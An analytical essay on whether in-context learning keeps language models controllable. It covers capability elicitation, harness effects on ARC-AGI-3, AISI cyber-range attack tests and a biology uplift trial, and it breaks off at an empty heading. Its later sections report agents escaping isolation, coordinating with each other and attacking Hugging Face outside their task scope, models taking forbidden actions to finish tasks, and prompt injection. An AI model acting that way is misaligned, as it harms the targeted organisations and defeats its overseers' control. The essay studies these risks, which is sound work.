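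On this account, models can therefore do quite a lot. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial reject the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' term for systems that string words together by probability. They describe a test that defines an invented verb, "to plest", as to be scared of something, and then uses it in a sentence with an ambiguous "they". Models can work out who the pronoun refers to, although the verb appeared nowhere in their training. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned the made-up idiom "winking at pringles", meaning to indulge in frivolity. It could then work out that people who spend a meeting "winking at a bunch of chips" are unlikely to get much done.

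In the same experiment, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had trouble with a sentence that combined two invented idioms, one about severing communication and one about having a deep conversation. People could consistently explain what the combination meant. The paper concludes that models can extend a clear definition to a new case but struggle when they have to connect several definitions themselves.

The authors describe instruction tuning in two ways that are in some tension. They argue that tuned models have no new abilities because base and tuned models share one mechanism. To show that tuned models are more than parrots, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial write that instruction tuning "enables a different mechanism", in which a model treats an instruction as a directive to build an implicit context for the task. Both statements can probably be true, since a model could use the same priors but reach them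 by a different route. But if the model builds the context itself, it does what the user's examples do for a base model. The comparison with examples then gives less reason to think that the user has already done the important part of the task.

### Remember, Understand and Apply

Bonial and colleagues use a scale from education, David Krathwohl's 2002 revision of Bloom's taxonomy, to describe the kind of reasoning they think models lack. The scale orders mental processes from simple to complex as Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyse, Evaluate and Create. Their argument concerns the first three.

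To Remember is to retrieve knowledge from long-term memory. To Understand is to work out the meaning of what one has been told, which includes explaining it, giving examples and classifying familiar cases. A pupil who has learned about verbs can say what a verb is and pick one out of a sentence. To Apply is to use a procedure in a given situation. In the paper's stricter version, the situation must also be new, and nobody can have pointed out the relevant generalisation. Its example is a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language.

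They argue that language models reach Understand but not Apply. Finding the generalisation belongs to Apply, but when a prompt contains examples, the user has already done this, and the model only has to compare the new case with those examples. Because each level on the scale depends on the levels below it, they infer that the models can't do the more advanced kinds of reasoning either.

The scale makes the claim more precise, but it was designed for people. A student who can evaluate an argument has usually mastered the simpler steps first. A language model has a vast memory and learned in a very different way, so its skills may not come in the same order. The paper also warns that a human observer can mistake memory for understanding, and that models carry out some kinds of evaluation and can create new texts. The scale also does not indicate which harmful tasks would require the Apply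 level. Adapting a published attack to a slightly different computer system might need only the levels below it.

### Predictions, and what would count against them

If the account is right, a model should do well on a task when its training data contain relevant priors, and badly on a version with the same logic when they do not. It should also depend heavily on the prompt, and fail when the wording does not lead it to priors it has. Base models fail without examples, which fits the prediction about prompts. For the prediction about training data, the cited evidence is mostly tests that change the usual assumptions of a familiar task, such as doing sums in base 9.

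Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial give an example from grammar. "She hammered the metal flat" and "She bought the apples fresh" have the same form, but hammering makes the metal flat, while buying doesn't make the apples fresh. GPT-4 and GPT-4o drew inferences from sentences with common constructions about as well as they did on a standard inference test. Their scores dropped substantially on rarer constructions that looked the same but meant something different. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial think the models were treating the rarer sentences as if they were common ones.

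In the position paper, Bonial and colleagues also set conditions for evidence against their view. To show that a model can Apply knowledge, a test must rule out both memorization and context-directed extrapolation as explanations of the model's success. Until somebody produces such evidence, they think extrapolation should be the default explanation.

The condition about memory is demanding but clear, and invented words or new puzzles can largely meet it. The condition about extrapolation is harder to use because there is no agreed way to predict how far models can extrapolate. Models' understanding of "plest" was counted as extrapolation from a definition, and their failure to combine two idioms was counted as a limit of extrapolation. Without an independent measure of which priors a task needs, almost any success or failure can fit the account. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial propose a partial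 remedy, which is to judge results against how common the relevant patterns are in the training data. This would make the account easier to refute, but for most commercial models only the developer could do it, because the data is confidential.

### Ability and task competence

Bonial and colleagues distinguish between a model's inherent abilities and its competence at a task. They use "ability" to mean something a model can carry over to unfamiliar cases, and they recommend testing for it with altered assumptions. They recommend ordinary tests when the question is only whether a model can do a particular task, even if its success relies on priors.

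A program trained only to play chess may beat every human player, but the authors would not credit it with advanced reasoning, because it cannot transfer what it has learned to a new domain. Similarly, if a language model has practised questions about social situations at work and can then answer questions about situations at home, they say it has generalised, but not far enough to count as emergent reasoning.

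This distinction is useful for studying how models think, but it makes the claim that models lack hidden abilities much narrower than it sounds. "Ability" here means general reasoning that does not depend on priors, whereas in discussions of safety it usually means being able to do the task. Following the paper's own advice, one would use an ordinary test of a dangerous task to find out whether a model can do it.

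### Agency and the limits of the claim

The authors' most direct answer to fears of an independent AI is that language models "will never gain 'agency' in the ICL setting", because what a model does there is always limited to what the user has put in through examples. They also doubt that studies of deceptive models show real intent, since the researchers in those studies simulate it through prompts. These arguments concern where a model's goals come from, so they are relevant to the fear that a model will act on a plan of its own. They do little to address the risk that a user will supply a harmful goal.

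The qualification "in the ICL setting" is important. Bonial and colleagues limit their claims to text-only models and exclude agents, systems that use tools, and future methods. They say they are not claiming that all future AI poses no threat, and that people should prepare for AI safety with a realistic view of how present models work.

The 2024 announcement contained no such exclusions, and neither did the policy post that Tayyar Madabushi published in February 2025, three months before the position paper. The paper is more careful than either, but it still describes language models' reasoning as predictable and controllable.

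The paper's exclusions can apply to systems built from the same models its claims cover. If a developer connects a covered text-only model to a web browser and a program that calls it repeatedly, the resulting system falls outside those claims, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

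## The case that an ability drawn out by a prompt is a real ability

In a comment under *Linkpost*, one reader of the preprint wrote that the situation would be "even more concerning" if its main finding were correct and in-context learning explained most emergent abilities. The reader argued that if people had found the known abilities by writing the right prompts, they would probably find many more by experimenting further, without much additional training.

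The commenter objected to the preprint's abstract, which presented the lack of emergent reasoning as a reason to worry less about safety. One of the study's authors replied that the results gave no reason to think models could plan or reason beyond what their prompts explicitly required. The author agreed that the abilities depend on prompts, but said that a task a model can solve this way is not really emergent, and that the same would be true of any new task people found. That position is consistent with there being more such tasks. Whether they count as emergent is a matter of classification, and someone worried about attacks on computer networks mainly wants to know whether a model can carry one out.

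The commenter's prediction is a guess, since a record of successful prompts doesn't show how many abilities remain to be found. A more careful objection, which doesn't depend on that prediction, is that explaining how a model does something doesn't show that it can't do it. People ordinarily judge an ability by what happens when someone tries, and a prompt casts doubt on a model's ability only if the prompt itself supplies that ability. This objection is a reconstruction from work by philosophers and computer scientists about AI models in general, not the Bath announcement.

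### How a model does a task and whether it can

An engineer can explain how a pocket calculator adds by tracing the currents through its circuits, but this doesn't show that the calculator can't add. In-context learning likewise explains how a base model uses a few solved puzzles to solve a new one, and there is only something to explain because the model does solve it.

Some explanations undermine a claim of ability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, discusses BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three simple rules could largely explain its scores, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote problems on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.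 In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its good answers were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

In both cases, the method works on familiar problems and fails on others that the ability ought to cover. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he picks out the vases in the worst condition, and these happen to be the forgeries, he gets every answer right without being able to detect a forgery. But if a rule of thumb gave him the right answer for all vases, Harding and Sharadin think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it.

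Explaining a model's successes by in-context learning, then, shows what the model cannot do only if one also finds cases where in-context learning fails. Bonial and colleagues accept that in-context learning carries over to new cases. Their evidence of failure, from sums in base 9 and rare grammatical constructions, shows where the ability stops. In-context learning also seems to improve with scale. Tayyar Madabushi, in the LessWrong discussion, took this as a reason to call it predictable, but it also means that a larger model may do more with the same prompt.

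Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of test questions right. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance. One scientist credits LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding because it scores higher, while another prefers EQUATION because of how it works inside.

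Lu and colleagues were asking something like the second scientist's question. Someone deciding whether to stand clear of a falling object cares more about whether the prediction is right. How the programs work still matters to that person, because only EQUATION can give an answer for a time that isn't in LOOK-UP's table. Similarly, an account of how language models solve tasks can help predict which untested tasks they will fail at, but somebody has to make those predictions and check them for the dangerous tasks in particular.

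### What a model would do if it tried

People often have abilities they aren't using. A swimmer asleep on a beach can still swim, because she would swim if she got into the water and tried. Philosophers call this idea the conditional analysis and have worked on it since the early twentieth century. In the simplest version, someone who would do something if they tried is able to do it.

Harding and Sharadin adapt the analysis to AI models. In their terms, a query is a single instance of a task, such as a pair of numbers to add, and each query has a standard for success. The background conditions are the other details of the test, including the wording of the prompt, any examples in it and the method for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. They suggest that most people who test models treat a model as having an ability if it succeeds reliably across queries under some set of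 background conditions.

This idea rightly rules out a program that picks every token at random and occasionally prints a correct sum by luck. It also allows for conditions that hide an ability, such as poor lighting that makes Kevin misjudge a vase. But it is too permissive, because a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

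*A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if doing the task is the aim that best explains the model's output, the model succeeds.*

When a model's output meets the "if" clause, they say for short that the model is trying to do the task, without claiming that it has intentions. One way to test for trying is to change the input and check that the answer changes if, and only if, the change matters to the task. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should produce 58, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should still produce 57. The model that is following the order to output 57 will fail the first check.

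To find out whether a model has an ability, a tester writes many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The tester then discards every output that was not an attempt at the task and looks for a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. If the tester discards nearly all the outputs, the remaining ones are weak evidence for or against the ability.

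This procedure changes how to interpret the base models' failures in the Bath and Darmstadt experiments. A base model that receives only a question may not treat it as a question to answer, just as GPT-3 treated the opening of a news story as a tweet. Without examples, LLaMA-2 13B scored far below guessing on school maths, probably because most of its outputs were not attempts to choose an answer. A tester following Harding and Sharadin would discard those outputs and try another prompt. The model's score on ordering puzzles is harder to interpret, because a score close to guessing doesn't by itself show whether the model tried to solve the puzzles and failed or was doing something else.

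On Harding and Sharadin's account, worked examples help partly by getting a model to try the intended task, while chain-of-thought prompting makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. Their view of examples is close to Bonial and colleagues' idea that examples select the relevant training priors, so the two groups could agree about most of what happens when a base model reads a few solved puzzles. They would still disagree about whether a model that needs the examples has the ability. On the conditional analysis, it does if it then succeeds reliably.

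Harding and Sharadin apply the same analysis to refusals. They argue that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, such as writing hate speech, and not whether it succeeds when it tries. They point out that this training makes few changes to the weights compared with earlier training, and that a well-chosen prompt can get round it.

Harding and Sharadin also admit a difficulty. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a requirement, borrowed from the philosophical literature, that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce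 text that carries it out.

Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying has limits. It works well for addition, where it is obvious which changes matter, but less well for translation, where almost any change to the wording may matter. Because outputs alone can't always show what a model is doing, they expect that researchers will sometimes have to look inside it. How reliable a model has to be also depends on the task, and they note that for some harmful abilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. A model that wrote a working attack on one attempt in fifty would be a poor assistant, but it might still be useful to an attacker who could run it fifty times.

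### When the prompt supplies the ability

One weakness of looking for the best conditions is that a tester could write the answer into the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) address this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. They say a system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

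Their example is translating single words from French into English. A prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but including a French–English dictionary is unreasonable because knowing which English word matches each French one is the whole task. A model that succeeds with the dictionary has shown that it can look words up, which is a different ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer this as an informal account, and "reasonable" needs some interpretation. One way to interpret it is to ask whether someone who lacked the ability could have written the prompt. A person who knows no French can ask a model to behave like a translator, but would need to know the words already to write the dictionary.

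LLaMA 3's altered sums pass the test. The two examples, 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, don't contain the answer to 8 + 3 or show how to add 8 and 3. The model had to find a rule that fit both examples and apply it to new numbers. A prompt comparable to the dictionary would be a table of altered sums that already included 8 + 3 = 12.

In this case, the examples are part of the question. Without them, the answer to 8 + 3 is 11, and neither a person nor a model could know that the tester wanted 12. So failing at altered addition without examples isn't evidence that a model lacks the ability. One correct answer isn't much evidence that the ability is reliable. To check further, a tester could replace 8 + 3 with 9 + 3, which should give 13, or change the examples to 1 + 3 = 6 and 7 + 12 = 21, so that 8 + 3 should give 13.

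The puzzle about five books on a shelf is a harder case because the question is complete without examples. A person could work out from the clues that the black book is leftmost. When a base model can't do this until it has seen a few solved puzzles, it is fair to suspect that the examples contribute something important.

The examples show the model that it should reply with the name of one object, and they may suggest a way of finding it. They don't give the answer, since they concern other arrangements of other objects. To check that the model is using the clues, a tester could swap "left" and "right" throughout them while still asking for the leftmost book. The order would then be red, purple, gray, blue, black, so the answer should change from black to red. Listing the original clues in a different order should not change the answer. If a model passed many such checks, we would have good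 reason to say it can solve the puzzles, even if it always needed the examples.

Even with real examples, LLaMA-2 13B did little better than guessing on ordering puzzles, so the conditional analysis gives no reason to credit it with that ability. Examples greatly improved its performance on social situations, which is better evidence of an ability that it had but did not show without them.

Bonial and colleagues would reply that whoever chose the examples had already done the difficult part. If so, it may be wrong to credit the ability to the model alone. Chen and colleagues leave room for this view when they list what people can mean by an AI system. One meaning is a distributed system, made up of a trained model and its resources, which may include a person. They suggest asking whether ChatGPT and the person guiding it through a logic problem understand the problem "as a unit". The two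 together may have an ability that neither has separately.

One can test how much the examples contribute by giving the same ones to different models. Every model in the GPT-3 family was given worked sums in the prompt, but only the largest could then add three-digit numbers fairly reliably, so the difference must lie in the models. The Bath and Darmstadt results for base models given examples support the same conclusion. By contrast, putting a French dictionary in the prompt would presumably narrow the gap between a model that had learned French and one that hadn't.

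The reply is also weaker when the person prompting the model doesn't need to know how to do the task. Someone writing a prompt about bookshelves can copy solved puzzles from a book without knowing how to solve them. In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' SampleGen experiment, no person wrote the examples.

But the reply still holds for tasks in which finding the pattern is most of the achievement. Suppose a new kind of weapon depended on an undiscovered chemical principle, and a model could apply the principle only after someone had shown it several cases. The person who discovered the principle would have supplied most of what made the result dangerous. If the method is already in textbooks, the user may only be identifying which method to use.

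The definition also makes it difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. One reasonable prompt that works shows that the ability is there, but however many prompts fail, a better one might exist. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point, and they call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. Lu and colleagues deliberately tested base models without the examples that help them most, which was a sensible way to find out what the examples were doing, but not to find the most that a model can do.

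### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A scaffold can contribute more than a prompt, and a recent case involving ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on both how many games a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

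In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. ARC Prize gives every developer's model this same minimal interface, so that it can compare them fairly. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a developer has designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. Here are the scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games, by the amount of reasoning the testers asked for:

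| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most people compare the best figures in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort settings. Changing the harness raised the score by about 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and about 80 at the low setting. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at the maximum. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

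The adapter preserves reasoning that Astra has already produced. It doesn't contain the rules of any game, let alone a solution, so the harness shouldn't get the credit for Astra's performance. By the reasonable-prompt test, the adapter is much closer to good lighting for Kevin than to a dictionary for a translator.

OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out much of the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score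 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself and has an interest in a testing method that makes its models look better. The result is still useful here, partly because it is so far below Astra's. Sol had similar help with its memory and scored 38.3%, whereas Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The games were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the harness alone clearly doesn't produce a nearly perfect score. In the Standard harness, where both models had the minimal interface, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol's official score was 7.8%. TNW criticises the widespread comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which it had also published, because that comparison changes both the model and the harness.

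ARC Prize also tried Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which gave it a protected space where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had no comparable help. That caution is sensible when comparing Astra with people, but when judging Astra's ability, it matters who wrote the tools. Astra wrote its own, whereas a finished maze solver supplied by ARC Prize would have been a kind of dictionary.

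### The model or the system

Whether to credit the 99.9% to Astra or to Astra with its adapter depends on where one draws the boundary of the model, which Harding and Sharadin think is largely a matter of convention. They identify a language model with its architecture and weights. Even to produce a sentence, these need other software to convert text into tokens and choose each next token. So nobody can test a language model through conversation without some scaffold, and the 62.7% is also a score for Astra with a scaffold.

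By that convention, both harnesses are background conditions. Astra then has whatever ability it reliably shows in the better harness, and it scored lower in the Standard harness because that harness held it back. Harding and Sharadin make an exception for very complex scaffolds, such as those that chain many model calls together, which they would treat as creating a new model. Keeping a record of earlier reasoning seems too simple to count as such a scaffold, but PRO-LONG is closer to being one.

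ARC Prize draws the boundary more tightly because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, and because it wants to compare models from different companies on equal terms. For those purposes, managing a limited set of notes is part of the challenge, and 62.7% is the relevant result. ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things.

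For someone assessing a product, the system matters more than the model because people use the system. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already retain reasoning and condense long conversations, so a test without those features could underestimate what these products can do. The system can also be less capable than the model inside it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output before a user sees it. The filter removes the harmful ability from the system but not from the model, so anyone who could run the model without the filter could still use that ability.

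A claim about language models in general has to cover the other systems that people could build from them, and the two ARC-AGI-3 columns show how much difference a new harness can make. The games are harmless and have fixed rules, so the scores don't measure danger, but they are a reason not to treat a low score in one harness as the limit of a model's ability. If people can obtain the weights, tests with even the best prompt and harness may understate the risk. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition leaves out abilities that a user could easily bring out by training the model further.

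For misuse, it may not matter much whether the ability is the model's own. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and observe that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model that couldn't create it alone. A prompt containing half the solution would fail the reasonable-prompt test, so it wouldn't show that the model has the ability. But if that half is easy to find and the other half used to require an expert, the person who writes the prompt can now do something they couldn't do before.

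## Whether needing instructions makes a model controllable

In 2024 the University of Bath argued that language models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction, and that this keeps them controllable, predictable and safe. Even if a model never does anything difficult until someone tells it to, it could still be dangerous. The wrong person might give it instructions, or it might do things nobody asked for while carrying them out.

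Misuse by the wrong person depends mainly on a model's ability, whereas keeping within instructions is also a matter of propensity.

Developers can limit both dangers by training models to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Somebody has to build and maintain these controls, because a model's need for instructions doesn't provide them.

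### Attacking a network on request

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has tested what models can do when a user asks for something dangerous. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results for a new model from Anthropic. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

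AISI stresses that it had "explicitly directed" Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. The model did what its user told it to do, as the Bath researchers would expect from their account of how language models work. But the result also shows that a model can be dangerous because it follows instructions.

The simulated company was an easy target because it had no active defenders and nothing penalized the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so it could probably do better than 3 in 10.

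AISI has since tested newer models on The Last Ones and on a harder network called Zero Energy:

| Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
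| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the earlier one. AISI noted that notable jumps in ability can happen without the release of a new model, which makes it harder to defend the claim that language models are predictable.

The results for Zero Energy came out in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave this network much stronger protection and did not plant a route through it. It gave the models only an objective, to take administrative control of the research systems. They had to form hypotheses about the network, test them and build some of their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

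These tests also had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. A real attacker would still have to get into a network and avoid its security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

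Even so, Zero Energy makes the need for "explicit instruction" less reassuring. The University of Bath predicted that larger models would get better at following "explicit and detailed prompts". AISI's objective was explicit but not detailed, and the models worked out the details themselves. If "explicit instruction" means only that someone has to name the goal, the models did need it, but needing that much instruction does not make a model harmless.

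Victims also have little reason to care whether an attack is original. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in one of the company's own tests. Bonial and colleagues could reasonably say that the model had extrapolated from the many vulnerabilities described in its training data, but the software would be just as insecure.

Most people can't use these models with the safeguards off, which is a real obstacle to misuse. But developers added those safeguards, and people can sometimes get round them. AISI has developed an automated way to find prompts that defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. It has also found that two recent models with openly available weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone with enough computing power can run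 an open-weight model without its developer's classifiers.

### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence from biology is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could also be used for harm. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet. Half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the rest could not use language models.

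The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw without models, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't increase it tenfold.

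The models also appeared to provide some benefit short of full success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The benefit may have been modest because novices didn't know how to use the models well. They got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but had trouble with a task that required analysing genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although they could have used one to show a model what they were looking at.

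Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may have lacked the prompting skill to use the models well, even after four hours of training. They also found that heavier use of models did not predict success at growing cells. This fits their suggestion but isn't strong evidence for it, because people who are stuck may send more messages. The trial can't show whether an expert would have got correct answers from the same models. Some of the difficulty was physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

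The argument from Bath gains some support if harm depends on the user's skill at elicitation, because a dangerous ability is less worrying when only an expert can bring it out, especially one who could have done the work anyway. But the network tests suggest that the skill a user needs depends on the task. Participants in the laboratory had to judge each answer, decide what to ask next and carry out the work by hand, whereas a model on the simulated networks could try something, see whether it had worked and try again.

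AISI's staff needed skill to set up those tests, but once somebody has built a good scaffold, other people can use it without knowing how to build one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of models with better interfaces and laboratory automation. They also expect novices to get better at using models. So the need for skilled elicitation is a barrier to misuse, but other people can lower it.

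Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych can fairly reply that they always accepted that people could misuse the models. But an attack on a company's network is much more serious than their example of fake news, and the model's need for instructions doesn't limit what a user can ask it to attack.

### How an agent writes its own context

A chatbot's user writes most of the text the model works from, at least at first. When a scaffold runs the model as an agent, a person still writes the first instruction, but most of the context soon comes from other sources.

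Each step goes as follows. The model reads its context and produces an output, such as a command to run a program. The scaffold carries out the command and gets a result, such as a file or an error message. It then adds both to the context, and the model reads the longer context before deciding what to do next. If C is the context at step t, A the model's output and R the result, then

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + Aₜ + Rₜ

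where "+" means adding one text to the end of another. Suppose the original instruction is 200 tokens long, and each output and its result together come to 500. After 100 steps, the context contains 50,200 tokens, and the person wrote 0.4% of them. When the context gets too long, the scaffold may have the model summarise it, so that even the record of earlier events is partly the model's own work.

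Real runs can be far longer. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Much of this total may be the same text counted again each time the model reread it, but the objective AISI wrote must have been a tiny part.

The argument that in-context learning keeps a model under its user's control depends on how much of the context the user wrote. On this account, the context determines which training priors a model draws on, so a user who wrote the context has a good deal of influence over that choice. After a hundred steps, the context also contains the model's own plans and the results of its actions, and much of the choice depends on those instead.

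The original instruction still matters, presumably more than its share of the words would suggest, since developers train models to follow their users. But a model can misread it early and build on the mistake without anyone having to approve each step.

Other people can also get text into the context. An agent that reads a web page or an email may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is known as prompt injection. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Models need this protection because they must not only follow instructions well but also follow the right ones.

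In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial and colleagues say they exclude agents because "additional state, feedback, and explicit computation can materially alter model capability". They even hope their account of the limits of text-only models will encourage work on systems that go beyond them. Excluding agents is a sensible restriction on a scientific claim, but it leaves out the systems in which a model is most able to act without supervision.

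### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the incident. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

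OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a computer security test. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score their answers. METR describes agents that joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

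No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but many of them were following instructions from other agents. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found that in 9 of them the agent had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also achieved things together that METR thinks they could not have achieved alone. A group of models that need instructions can therefore do a great deal that no person has asked for, because the models can instruct one another.

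Most of the agents in OpenAI's tests did not take part, though many may never have discovered that they could communicate. The investigation was also limited, because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse the huge amount of material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

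Models had also been overstepping their limits in less spectacular ways. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cyber abilities sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to complete a task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

Unclear instructions may partly explain why models took unsanctioned actions in one AISI exercise. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, August 2026) reported that AISI had recorded 19 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, in an exercise involving seven models and 122 runs. The prompt said which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that they could not. But OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the actions, notes that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed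 to use the open internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

In other cases the instructions were wrong. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that believes such instructions can break into a real company's computers while doing what it was told. Anthropic then searched a very large number of transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious, which suggests that such events were rare in its testing.

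Tayyar Madabushi has long advised users to spell out what they want, and these incidents show why that is good advice. They also show that it is hard to follow, because a person would have to anticipate everything an agent might do in pursuit of a goal and be right about where the agent was working. Control that depends on this much foresight isn't inherent in the model.

### A test of unrequested attacks

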